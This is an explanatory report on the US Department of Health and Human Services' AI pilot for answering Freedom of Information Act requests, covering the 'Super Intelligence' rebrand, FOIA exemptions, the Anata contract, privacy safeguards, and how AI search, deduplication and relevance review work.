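# The HHS "Super Intelligence" pilot for Freedom of Information Act requests

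## What HHS announced and the law it applies to

The "Super Intelligence" pilot is a US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) trial of an AI system that helps staff answer requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA gives anyone a right to a federal agency's records unless a specific exemption applies. HHS includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, so its files contain patients' medical details, companies' trade secrets and officials' internal debates as well as public business. Before releasing a record, staff must find it, read it and redact, or remove, whatever the law protects.

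On 24 November 2026 HHS launched a website named "Radical Transparency", which it said brings tens of thousands of government records into one searchable place (HHS, 2026). At about the same time it published a short, undated description of the pilot, the *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. HHS links the two, as it expects the pilot system to help it release records "rapidly and proactively". By 30 November the trade press had covered both. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026) reported that the department's stated aim was a more efficient and responsive FOIA programme.

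HHS says the system works on a request from search to delivery. FOIA staff can use it to search the agency's record systems directly, a function HHS had just launched when it wrote the overview. The system accepts records in many formats, identifies duplicates, helps staff judge which records the request covers, and proposes redactions to protect privacy, commercial information or trade secrets, or on other statutory grounds. According to HHS, it considers context, gives reasons for every decision, and refers to agency guidance and the requirements of the case. It does the first level of review, which is the initial marking of a record. HHS analysts do the second, reviewing and approving all of the system's suggestions.

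All of this comes from HHS's own brief description of the project. The description does not name the supplier, the AI model or the participating FOIA offices, though contract and privacy documents suggest the supplier is a company called Anata Inc. HHS gives some speed and accuracy figures from tests and forecasts that the project will save taxpayers millions of dollars over time.

### The name

"Super Intelligence", or SI, is the federal government's current term for AI of any kind. President Donald Trump proposed it to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". On 29 September,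 about a week after the speech, he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

Executive Order 14434 has modest legal reach. The law firm Wiley Rein reviewed its terms in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The order uses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition arguably covers an email spam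 filter.

Outside the federal government, "superintelligence" means something far more demanding. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Guy Zidkia, the head of an AI company, who defines it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Some members of Congress want to prohibit such systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. So a reader who sees the phrase "secure, tailored Super Intelligence" in the HHS overview can conclude only that the department is using AI, not how capable the system is.

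Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit proposed legislative language on a federal definition of "super intelligence", possible changes to existing references to AI in statutes, and any further executive action (Dickey, 2026, *AI by any other name?*). The deadline was 28 November 2026. No draft appears to have become public, and on 6 December Giella was still using the borrowed definition.

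Agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. The State Department told its staff in October to use it in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records alone, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. Yet Giella found a State Department page that calls one initiative a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. In an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence, half of the 12 listed projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Papers from before 29 September predate the new term, so anyone following the HHS pilot will probably miss them by searching only for "Super Intelligence".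 These papers include the privacy form that HHS completed on its AI redaction software in July 2026.

### What the Freedom of Information Act requires

Congress passed FOIA in 1966. The Act applies to the executive branch, including HHS and its agencies, but not to Congress or the federal courts. "Any person" may make a request, including foreign nationals, companies, newspapers and state governments as well as US citizens. Requesters need not give a reason, but they must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. Agencies must hand over existing records but need not create new ones or answer questions.

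The agency normally has 20 working days from the day the right office receives the request to decide whether it will comply. A letter of acknowledgement does not meet that deadline. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2013, in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission*, that within this time the agency must gather and review the records and tell the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why. The agency must then promptly provide the records it is releasing. In "unusual circumstances", such as a very large volume of records or the need to consult another agency, it can take ten more working days if it notifies the requester in writing. Requests still open after the legal deadline make up the backlog.

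An agency may withhold information only on one of nine grounds:

1. Information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy.
2. Matters that relate solely to an agency's internal personnel rules and practices.
3. Information that another federal statute bars from release.
4. Trade secrets, and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside the federal government.
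5. Letters and memoranda within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain from the agency.
6. Personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy.
7. Law enforcement records whose release would cause one of six listed harms.
8. Reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions.
9. Geological and geophysical information about wells.

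Exemptions 4 to 7 matter most for the pilot. Exemption 4 comes up often at HHS because companies have to send the FDA their formulas, manufacturing methods and test data. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An analyst usually cannot tell from the page alone whether a company keeps a given figure private.

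Exemption 5 covers several legal privileges. Two are familiar from ordinary litigation and protect confidential legal communications between an agency and its lawyers, and material that lawyers prepare for a case. A third, the deliberative process privilege, protects drafts, opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. Agencies must generally release the plain facts in such a document, unless the facts are so closely tied to the advice that releasing them would reveal it. The privilege does not apply to records that were already 25 years old when requested.

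Under Exemption 6, staff weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in seeing how the government does its work, so a name can be exempt in one record and public in another. A patient who reported a side effect has a strong claim to privacy, while the senior official who approved the drug generally has a very weak one. At HHS, Exemption 7 can apply to records from health care fraud investigations, for example. The six harms it covers are interference with enforcement proceedings, an unfair trial, an unwarranted invasion of privacy, exposure of a confidential source, disclosure of investigative techniques that would help people evade the law, and danger to someone's life or safety.

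Even where an exemption applies, an agency must release any portion of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt text, so one trade secret in a 40-page report does not justify withholding the whole report. Where technically feasible, staff must also mark the place of each deletion, the amount of text removed, and the exemption they relied on.

Congress added the other rule in 2016. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits release. The second condition mostly concerns Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects from disclosure. The harm rule has had its greatest effect on Exemption 5. In 2021 the same appeals court held, in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI*, that an agency must explain concretely why releasing the particular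 kind of material would damage its deliberations in that context, and cannot rely on the general idea that disclosure chills discussion. An analyst or a software tool therefore cannot justify withholding a document just by recognising that it is a draft.

### How staff answer a request by hand

To illustrate the work a request involves, suppose a reporter in Ohio writes to the FDA on Monday 2 November 2026 and asks for its 2025 emails about bacteria at an eye-drop factory and the inspection reports.

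In the first stage, intake, staff in the FOIA office log the request, give it a tracking number, check that it describes the records clearly enough and work out the fees. A journalist pays only for copies beyond the first 100 pages. The office then queues the request, often separating simple cases from complex ones. The 20 working days, which exclude weekends, Veterans Day and Thanksgiving, end on 2 December.

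The next step is to search for the records. The FOIA office seldom holds them itself, so an analyst writes to the parts of the FDA that dealt with the factory, and employees there search their mailboxes and shared folders, usually by keyword and between other duties. An employee who searches for "bacteria" will miss records where a colleague wrote "Pseudomonas" instead, and nobody is likely to notice later. In this example, the employees send back 3,000 emails and attachments.

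Many of these are copies. An email to eight people sits in eight mailboxes and turns up again in the quoted text of every reply. The analyst removes the duplicates to save reading time and because two people working on separate copies of an email may black out different lines. Perhaps 2,000 items remain. The analyst then reads each one to decide whether it is responsive, meaning that it falls within the reporter's request, and sets aside the messages about other factories. That leaves 400 responsive records.

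First-level review is the slow part. An analyst goes through the 400 records line by line and marks each exempt passage with the number of its exemption: the formula of the drops (Exemption 4), a draft recommendation on whether to send the company a warning letter (5), the name of a patient who lost sight in one eye (6), and the identity of an employee who confidentially tipped off investigators (7). The analyst must leave in any other text that still makes sense without the exempt passages.

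If the FDA is then considering releasing information that the manufacturer might regard as confidential, it generally has to notify the company and give it time to object. It also consults any other agency with a substantial interest in a record. After that, a more experienced analyst, sometimes with a lawyer, does a second-level review, correcting wrong markings and checking that the same passage is treated the same way throughout. Finally, the office makes copies from which nobody can recover the deleted text and sends them to the reporter with a letter that lists the exemptions and explains how to appeal.

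HHS says that manual tasks in this process caused significant delays. The pilot's listed functions cover search, duplicates, responsiveness, first-level marking and delivery. HHS mentions no function for notifying companies or consulting other agencies, so the time requests spend waiting on them would presumably stay the same.

### Three technical terms

HHS does not identify the type of AI model behind the system, but it is probably a large language model, because HHS says the system considers context and gives reasons for its decisions. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can read a passage in context and write an answer about it.

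Recall and precision are the usual measures of how well a system picks items out of a collection. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the system selects. Precision is the share of the selected items that are relevant. In the invented request, 400 of the 2,000 emails are responsive. If a system selects 450 emails and 360 of them are responsive, its recall is 360 ÷ 400, or 90%, and its precision is 360 ÷ 450, or 80%. The reporter would never see 40 responsive emails, and an analyst would have to remove 90 nonresponsive ones.

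The same arithmetic applies to redaction, where the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A system with low recall leaves exempt information, such as the patient's name, visible, while one with low precision over-redacts, withholding text that the law requires the agency to release. Recall and precision have to be read together, because a system that blacked out every word would score 100% on recall but be useless to the reporter.

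## The contract, the approvals and the handling of personal data

HHS began buying an AI redaction system 14 months before it described the pilot. In a notice published on 23 September 2025, headed "HHS Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Redaction Tool Pilot", HHS (2025) proposed to hire Anata Inc. without inviting competing bids. Other companies had until 30 September to respond.

HHS did not wait that long. The contract period began on 29 September, according to HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 75P00125C00030* (2025), an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts. HHS staff last edited the contract's record on 25 September, two days after the notice appeared, so the department had apparently chosen a contractor while rivals could still formally put themselves forward. HHS may have hurried because some budgets lapse when the federal financial year ends on 30 September, though it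 did not give this as a reason.

The contract was worth $3,678,300 and ran for seven months, to 29 April 2026, or about $525,000 a month. The price was fixed rather than charged by the page. HHS expects the pilot to save "millions of dollars". Any estimate of the net savings would have to subtract the contract price and whatever the department has spent on the system since April.

### The case for skipping competition

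Federal purchasing rules normally require agencies to let companies compete for a contract of this size. According to the contract record, HHS used an exception for work that only one supplier can do, so it had to show that no other company could meet its needs.

HHS's main argument was that Anata had developed its own large language models for finding sensitive information and held exclusive rights to the redaction engine built around them. HHS said it had also looked at other products, but some were not accurate enough, and others failed the security requirements of the department's chief information officer or would not be ready in time. It did not name these products in the notice or publish any scores for them. Anata's exclusive rights prove little, because most software companies have exclusive rights to their own products, and a competitor's product might do the job equally well.

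HHS also called Anata the only vendor it had found with "demonstrated FOIA-specific redaction expertise", but acknowledged in the same notice that the system "has not been successfully deployed in similar federal environments". These statements are hard to reconcile, since FOIA applies only to federal agencies. HHS may have meant the training of Anata's staff, which it mentioned, or the system's design. It is also unclear whether no agency had tried the system or one had tried it without success. As evidence, HHS cited the system's use in comparable private-sector settings, and demonstrations in which it outperformed manual review and software based on fixed rules or templates. HHS gave no details of the documents used in those demonstrations.

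A pilot is a reasonable way to try an unproven system, but HHS would have learned much more about whether Anata's was the best if it had given the same records to two or three suppliers.

The department also argued that the work was urgent, saying that its FOIA backlog and "litigation exposure" ruled out even a limited competition. The legal risk is real, because a requester can sue as soon as an agency misses its deadline. However, federal procurement law does not let an agency avoid competition because it failed to plan ahead, and a backlog usually takes years to build. The law has a separate exception for unusual and compelling urgency, but the contract record does not cite it.

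HHS attached a written justification to the notice. Officials use this formal document to explain and approve the lack of competition, and it is the most likely place to find the names of the rejected products and the accuracy they had to reach.

Seven weeks after the contract's end date, HHS staff were filling in a privacy form that described the Anata system as still in its "Test" phase. The department signed the form in July. HHS has not announced whether it extended the contract, signed a new one or kept using the software on some other terms.

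### Whether the pilot uses Anata's system

The evidence that Anata supplies the pilot system is circumstantial but fairly strong.

The contract's official description is "AI/LLM-based automated review and redaction system", where LLM stands for large language model. HHS used almost the same wording in its latest Chief FOIA Officer report, an annual account of how it runs its FOIA programme. There it wrote that the Office of the Secretary, its headquarters, was piloting an "AI/LLM-based automated review and redaction solution". The pilot's stated purpose was to test how well AI could judge whether records were responsive and identify the exemptions that applied to them.

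HHS's July privacy form, the *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026), connects Anata to the same office. It covers a product called the Anata AI Redaction Suite, lists the head of the FOIA division in the Office of the Secretary as the contact, and gives the system's internal address as portal.foia.hhs.gov. HHS states in the form that the AI suggests redactions "based on the context of the document, and HHS guidance", and that people review the suggestions. The pilot overview similarly describes the use of context and agency guidance, with human approval.

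The documents do not match in every respect, as a comparison of the functions they cover shows.

| | Purchase notice, September 2025 | Chief FOIA Officer report, May 2026 | Privacy assessment, July 2026 | Pilot overview, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judging responsiveness | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Finding duplicates | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
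| Searching record systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, newly launched |
| Supplier | Anata | Not named | Anata | Not named |

HHS may have added functions over the year. In July it promised to update the privacy assessment if future uses of AI created new privacy risks. Alternatively, the "end-to-end" system in the overview could combine Anata's redaction software with search and duplicate-finding tools from other companies. In that case Anata would still supply the redaction software, but the privacy assessment would cover only part of the pilot.

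The overview could describe one of HHS's other projects, but this is less likely. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) has been building its own AI tool for reviewing and redacting large sets of documents. According to HHS, the tool focuses on withholding under Exemption 4, Exemption 6 and the privacy part of Exemption 7. CMS planned to have analysts test it around the end of 2025. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* says that the Health Resources and Services Administration, an HHS agency that supports care in underserved areas, has also listed an AI agent for answering FOIA requests but had not yet put it into use. Neither project fits the overview as closely as the headquarters pilot does.

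HHS could settle the question by naming the supplier. An updated privacy assessment covering searching and duplicates, or a contract amendment adding those functions, would be nearly as good. The contract is an agency record, so anyone can request it under FOIA, although HHS might withhold some of Anata's technical or commercial details under Exemption 4.

If the pilot is Anata's, it has so far probably dealt mostly with requests to the Office of the Secretary. That could change, because HHS planned to put six of its nine FOIA centres, including those at headquarters and the National Institutes of Health, on a single tracking system during 2026. The six do not include CMS or the FDA. The reporter in the earlier example wrote to the FDA, which has moved to its own FOIA platform and is developing its own redaction aids.

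### FRED and the tools at other agencies

In September 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that HHS was developing an AI tool for FOIA called FRED with an unnamed contractor (summarised in Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*). The evidence here is not enough to link FRED to the Anata suite. FRED could be HHS's own name for the suite, because HHS was testing it at the time and has not publicised its supplier. But the name does not appear in the purchase notice, the contract record, the privacy assessment or the pilot overview, and "developing its own AI tool" would describe the CMS project at least as well.

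The *Post* also found that Customs and Border Protection was acquiring a Google tool for FOIA work and that the Interior Department was using tools from Microsoft. The Justice Department was using software from the AI company Veritone.

### Where the records go and who can see them

A federal agency generally has to assess the privacy risks of a new system that handles personal information about the public. HHS's form begins with a short screening, called the threshold analysis, and continues with a full privacy impact assessment if the system needs one. The Anata suite needed a full assessment, which a senior privacy official signed on 2 July 2026. It is valid until July 2029.

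The public can rarely read the privacy assessment for an AI system at HHS. FedScoop found that only one of the nearly 450 entries in the department's 2025 list of its AI uses indicated where to find the assessment. HHS marked the Anata form as not for public release, although a copy is on its website.

According to HHS, the system runs entirely inside the department's own account on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so HHS does not have to send records to servers that Anata controls. Nobody can reach the system from the open internet. Reviewers need a government computer, a connection to the department's private network and an HHS login, and they can open only the records in their assigned cases. The system locks an account for 15 minutes after five failed login attempts and ends a browser session after 15 minutes without activity. It encrypts documents in storage and in transit. These are sensible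 protections against outsiders, and the system is a considerable improvement on pasting records into a public chatbot.

HHS says the system holds personal information about a million or more people. Many of them are patients, or members of the public who once complained to the department. The information can include Social Security numbers, medical and criminal records, bank details, passport numbers and biometric identifiers. The system does not notify these people or ask for their consent. HHS says any notice or consent they were due falls under the processes through which it originally collected the records.

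Insiders are harder to guard against, because reviewers have to see personal information to decide what to redact. HHS listed users, administrators, developers and contractors as having access. The form requires a reason for each group's access. HHS gave reasons for the reviewers and for its own staff who oversee and administer the system, but none for the developers.

The security approval is also unclear. Before a federal system goes into use, a senior official normally has to sign an authorisation to operate, which accepts the system's security risks. HHS answered "Yes" when asked whether the Anata suite had one or came under one, but left blank the date and whether the agency or the contractor operates the system. It entered "Not Rated" for the security category, which normally reflects how much damage a breach could do. These may be clerical gaps for a system still in testing, but HHS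 was about to approve the use of real personal data in it.

### The log of withheld text

The system keeps an internal log of the redactions the AI recommends and what reviewers do with them. HHS says this log can contain the exact text of a redaction, and that the system keeps it for 18 months. A second set of logs goes to the department's central security monitoring and records actions, such as a reviewer changing a redaction, but not the redacted text.

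The internal log lets HHS check whether the AI marked the right words, see how often reviewers overrule it, and trace how a mistake happened. Without the text, an entry would show that someone removed a redaction on page 12 but not whether the redaction covered a patient's name or a page number.

But a log like this is in some ways more sensitive than the records it comes from. Someone who stole the 400 responsive emails in the earlier example would have to read through them to find anything damaging, whereas the log would contain just the formula, the injured patient's name and the informant's identity, along with similar details from every other case in the period. If the entries also include exemption numbers, a thief could pick out all the trade secrets at once. The log is also an additional copy that HHS has to protect even after it has deleted a working copy of the document. In the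 assessment, HHS describes encryption and access controls for the whole system but mentions no tighter restrictions on who can read this log.

Eighteen months is a compromise between these concerns, and it has a drawback for requesters. HHS keeps the official case file for six years after its final action on a request, or for three years after the courts finish the case, whichever is later. Requesters generally have six years to sue under FOIA. The final redactions will therefore usually still exist when someone challenges them, but the record of which ones the AI proposed and whether a reviewer changed them may be gone, unless HHS copies it to the case file or preserves it for the lawsuit.

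Recordings of user sessions could also capture exempt text. To help developers find bugs, Anata records about 10% of user sessions for later replay, as well as every session in which an error occurs. Session replay software typically reconstructs what was on a user's screen and what the user clicked or typed. HHS stated that this technology does not collect personal information. Because reviewers have unredacted records on their screens, that can be true only if the software hides the documents in its recordings. Many replay products can do this, but HHS does not say whether Anata's is set up to do so.

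### Testing and training on real records

HHS allows the personal information in the system to be used as test data to measure how accurately, efficiently and reliably the AI finds exempt text and picks the right exemption. The first version of the form seems to have left this out. On 8 June a privacy reviewer pointed out that a risk checklist for the same system mentioned testing, and asked for an explanation.

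There is a good argument for testing on real records, because invented ones tend to be too tidy. A system that finds every name in a neat invented letter may miss one in a crooked scan of a doctor's handwriting. But using real records may mean that more people handle the files, for a purpose that the people described in them never expected. HHS could reduce this risk by testing on a small sample and deleting the test copies afterwards. It has not published a sample size or a separate deletion date for test data.

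In training, the developer uses examples to change the model, whereas in testing, staff only compare its output with the right answer. Large language models can sometimes reproduce passages from the text they were trained on. A model trained on confidential HHS files could therefore reproduce parts of them in other work, including work for Anata's other customers.

HHS has made two statements about training the AI that seem to conflict. It wrote in the purchase notice that Anata's technology "is trained on specialized, HHS-specific records and data sets". In the privacy assessment, it wrote that the AI "will not be trained using PII [personally identifiable information] collected in the system". It added this assurance after a reviewer asked about training.

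Both statements can be true, because the notice describes training that had already happened by September 2025, while the assessment covers the handling of data in the system from then on. HHS publishes many records it has already released under FOIA, with redactions and exemption numbers, and Anata could have learned from those without seeing a confidential file. HHS could also have supplied records with the personal details removed. Or "trained" may be a loose description of a general-purpose model that works from written instructions about HHS's rules. HHS has not said which records Anata used or how Anata got them before it had this contract.

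The later promise is also limited to personal information, so its wording would still allow Anata to train models on a company's manufacturing method or an official's confidential advice. It does not clearly cover reviewers' corrections, which would be valuable to any company selling redaction software because they show where the AI went wrong and what an expert did instead. HHS answered "Both" when asked on the form whether the agency or the contractor owned the data in the system, but it says elsewhere on the form that the department owns the records. Anata's share may be only technical data about its own software. The contract presumably sets out what the company may keep and reuse, but HHS has not published those terms.

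### The rules for "high-impact" AI

Memo M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, requires agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses of AI. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out*, a use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses, including medical devices and biometric identification, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system is not.

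An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, write an assessment of its effects, monitor its performance and train the people who use it. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal. Agencies had until early April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. HHS still seems to be working under the same framework. On 22 October 2026 it was offering its AI compliance plan on a web page that it had reworded to refer to "SI".

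Agencies also have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. HHS listed nearly 450 in its 2025 inventory and classified only two as high-impact: a CMS identity-checking tool and a planned system for checking the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children. So HHS did not classify any FOIA tool as high-impact, including the agent at the Health Resources and Services Administration and the Anata suite, if the suite is in the inventory at all.

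HHS has not explained why it does not classify its FOIA tools as high-impact, but it might give the same reasons it gave for an AI system that extracts details from notices about separated migrant families. It decided that system was not high-impact because it had a narrow task and its output was not a principal basis for any decision. The same reasoning could apply to software that only proposes redactions for an analyst to approve. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the "principal basis" wording to avoid the safeguards. Other departments with large inventories classify a far larger share of their AI uses as high-impact, with 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs.

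Whether a redaction system's proposals are the principal basis for a decision should depend on how much the analysts rely on them. Withholding part of a record is a legal decision about a right Congress gave the requester, and leaving a patient's diagnosis visible can do that person lasting harm. If analysts read every page and regularly change the markings, the AI is an aid and HHS's probable view is sound. If they accept nearly all the markings, the AI's proposals are in effect the principal basis for the decision. HHS has not published how often its analysts change the proposed markings.

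A high-impact label would make little difference to a requester's right to appeal, which FOIA already provides, but it would have required HHS to test the system before deployment and assess in writing its likely effects on requesters and the people named in the records. The 2025 inventory dates from January 2026, before HHS described the full pilot, so the next edition will be the department's first chance to classify the system in its present form.

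## Searching for records, removing duplicates and judging relevance

A requester can see a redaction and challenge it, but cannot easily notice a record that the search missed or that the software set aside as a duplicate or as irrelevant. HHS describes searching, removing duplicates and judging relevance in a sentence or less each, and gives no separate test results for any of them. Document-review software generally uses a few standard methods, and the pilot system probably combines some of them.

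### Search

HHS does not name the record systems that FOIA staff can now search directly. They could be anything from email to grant databases. HHS also does not say whether AI does the searching or staff use an ordinary search box.

An analyst without direct access to records has to ask someone else to search them. For emails at HHS headquarters, this can mean sending a request to the department's IT office. HHS introduced an electronic form for these requests in 2024. IT staff may know nothing about the subject and will search for whatever the form specifies. In an appeal decided by the Department of Energy (2025), the requester wanted an email from a named employee about a colleague's involvement in blocking a "Stop Work". IT staff searched for that phrase in messages from the employee's addresses and found nothing. They would have missed the email if it had said "halting the job" instead.

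The analyst can also ask the employees who hold the records, known as custodians. Custodians know that everyone calls the eye-drop factory "Site 7", but they sometimes have reasons not to search thoroughly. In a FOIA request to HHS, the Center for Reproductive Rights (2026), a legal advocacy group, argued that agencies can no longer reasonably rely only on custodians, and that HHS must also use the most up-to-date tools available. This is a requester's argument, not a court ruling, but asking for both kinds of search makes sense because an analyst with direct access can try ten different wordings in an afternoon, and a custodian can suggest wordings the analyst missed.

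Most searches still depend on keywords. Baron and Wilczek (2026), in *FOIA’s Future*, cite a National Archives survey in which 18.6% of agencies reported using some form of AI for FOIA. In most cases this meant keyword searching, duplicate removal and automatic redaction of patterns such as Social Security numbers. Requesters and agencies often go to court over which keywords to use. In 2018 one judge complained that FOIA requests "are not a game of Battleship", in which the requester has to hit the exact phrase.

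Search by meaning instead uses a model to turn each passage and the analyst's question into embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train the model so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. If it first scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, a score near 1 means the texts are very similar and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

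Suppose each list has only three numbers. The question "bacteria at the eye-drop factory" becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), an email about Pseudomonas on the filling line becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), and one about the factory's car park becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8). The Pseudomonas email scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, even though it doesn't contain the word "bacteria", and the car park email scores 0.36.

Search by meaning gives every record a score, so somebody has to choose the cut-off. If it is too high, the search misses relevant records, and if it is too low, the search returns irrelevant ones. Search by meaning can also be poor at finding a particular batch number or surname. Keyword search is better at that, so many products combine the two. In its July privacy assessment, HHS said that the Anata suite uses "semantic analysis" as well as keywords, and it listed embeddings among the temporary files the suite creates.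 Embeddings are the main component of search by meaning, so the pilot already has that component if it uses Anata's software, but the assessment mentions only redaction as a use of AI.

Neither method can find records outside the connected systems, such as paper files and messages on personal phones. Both also work poorly on scans whose text the computer has misread. The law tolerates some of these gaps. The Department of Justice (2025) summarises a case, *Power the Future v. Department of the Interior*, in which a judge found the search adequate despite having "some sympathy" for a requester who could not get an employee's text messages because the phones had been lost and then damaged.

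### Describing an AI search under oath

If a requester sues over a search, the agency must show "beyond material doubt" that the search was "reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents". The agency does not have to prove that it found everything. It usually relies on a sworn declaration by an official. The declaration should list the search terms, describe the type of search, and state that staff searched all files likely to contain relevant records.

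The federal appeals court in Washington applied this test strictly in *Roger Hall v. CIA* (2025). The CIA had searched its operational files for reports of live sightings of American servicemen missing since the Vietnam War, and said it had found nothing. Judge Millett wrote for the court that the search terms were inadequate on their face. The CIA had searched for "Vietnam" but not "Laos", where some of the reported sightings took place, and for "image" but not "imagery". It had also left out "rescue" and "live sighting". Its lawyer could not say whether a search for a plural such as "POWs" would also find the singular. The CIA said its list was only a sample of its search terms, but it never supplied the rest. The court, quoting a 2024 decision in a case against HHS, said agencies may not leave out "obvious alternative terms" without a detailed justification.

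Searching by meaning would probably have avoided several of these mistakes, because words such as "image" and "imagery" tend to have similar embeddings. But it would be harder to explain to the court. The official would have no complete list of search terms to provide, and could not say in ordinary language why one email scored just above the cut-off and another just below it.

A declaration does not always need to include search terms. FOIA Advisor, a website that tracks these cases, reports that in *White v. Department of Agriculture* (2026) a federal court in Oklahoma accepted a search that used none, because of the nature of the request, how the department kept its records and the kind of information in the two databases involved. This helps HHS only a little, because describing the contents of a specialised database is much easier than describing how software ranked a million emails.

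*AI Meets FOIA Law* (2026) recommends that AI systems record the method and scope of each search, including the terms and every record system searched. For search by meaning, the record would also need the analyst's exact question, the version of the model, the cut-off score and the number of records above and below it. The system would have to save these details at the time of the search, because a later version of the model could rank the same emails differently. It would be more persuasive still if staff read a few hundred records from below the cut-off and told the court how many were relevant. Running the obvious keywords would also be prudent, in case a judge asks whether the agency searched for a word such as "Laos".

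### Duplicates

HHS already had tools for finding duplicates. In March 2025, it reported that the headquarters FOIA office had a tracking system that could find duplicates and "near duplicate" records. In May 2026, HHS wrote that CMS uses two commercial products, Microsoft Purview and Relativity, to remove duplicates in litigation cases.

Software generally finds exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, or hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from each file's contents. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a modern hashing formula, the chance that two different files share a fingerprint is negligible, so software can safely treat files with the same fingerprint as copies. But this method misses some copies. A memo saved as a Word file and again as a PDF has two fingerprints. The same email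 in two mailboxes may also have two, because each copy contains its own delivery data. Many tools therefore fingerprint only chosen parts of an email, such as the sender, date, subject, text and attachments.

A common way to find near-duplicates is to break each document into overlapping sequences of, say, three words, then divide the number of sequences that two documents share by the number that appear in either. A 400-word memo has 398 such sequences. Suppose an official changes "the drops are safe" to "the drops are not safe" in a second draft. The added word breaks two of the old sequences and creates three new ones, so the drafts share 396 out of 401, or 98.8%. A tool that treats anything above 95% as a duplicate would group the drafts together. If it kept only the first, the reporter would not learn that someone at the FDA had changed the conclusion.

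Handwriting causes a similar problem. If a manager prints an inspection report, writes "do not send this to the company yet" in the margin and scans it, text-recognition software may read the print and miss the note. The scan would then look like a copy of the unmarked report.

Email software can also group messages into threads and keep only the last message in each, which normally quotes all the others. This can save a lot of reading, but replies usually drop earlier attachments, people sometimes edit the text they quote, and a thread can split when two people answer the same message. A good tool keeps the final message of every branch and any earlier message whose text or attachments do not appear in a later one.

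Besides saving time, grouping copies keeps redactions consistent, because an analyst can redact one copy and have the software apply the same markings to the others. If an office releases two copies with different lines blacked out, a reader can compare them and recover much of the hidden text. But if the analyst misses a name in the first copy, it will be visible in all of them.

HHS says the pilot system "identifies" duplicates, which could mean that it labels them or removes them. It would be safer to combine exact copies automatically, keep a list of whose mailboxes they came from, and show near-duplicates to an analyst with the differences highlighted. The list matters because a reporter may care more about which officials received a warning than about what it said.

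### Relevance

HHS says that in the third stage the system "assists with responsiveness review", but its May report described AI "conducting responsiveness determinations". A system that only assists might just list the records most likely to be responsive first, while one that makes determinations would also discard records.

Lawyers have used software for this work for years, because both sides in a US lawsuit have to hand over relevant documents. In the older method, people label some documents as relevant or not, and a machine-learning program learns from their choices and ranks the rest. A court first approved this method in 2012. With a large language model, staff instead write instructions, and the model reads each document alongside them and returns a label, often with reasons and quotations. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study that used GPT-4 in a live legal matter, gave the model the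 same kind of written guide that lawyers already prepare for human reviewers. As of January 2026, no court had declared this newer method reasonable for deciding which documents are responsive, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026).

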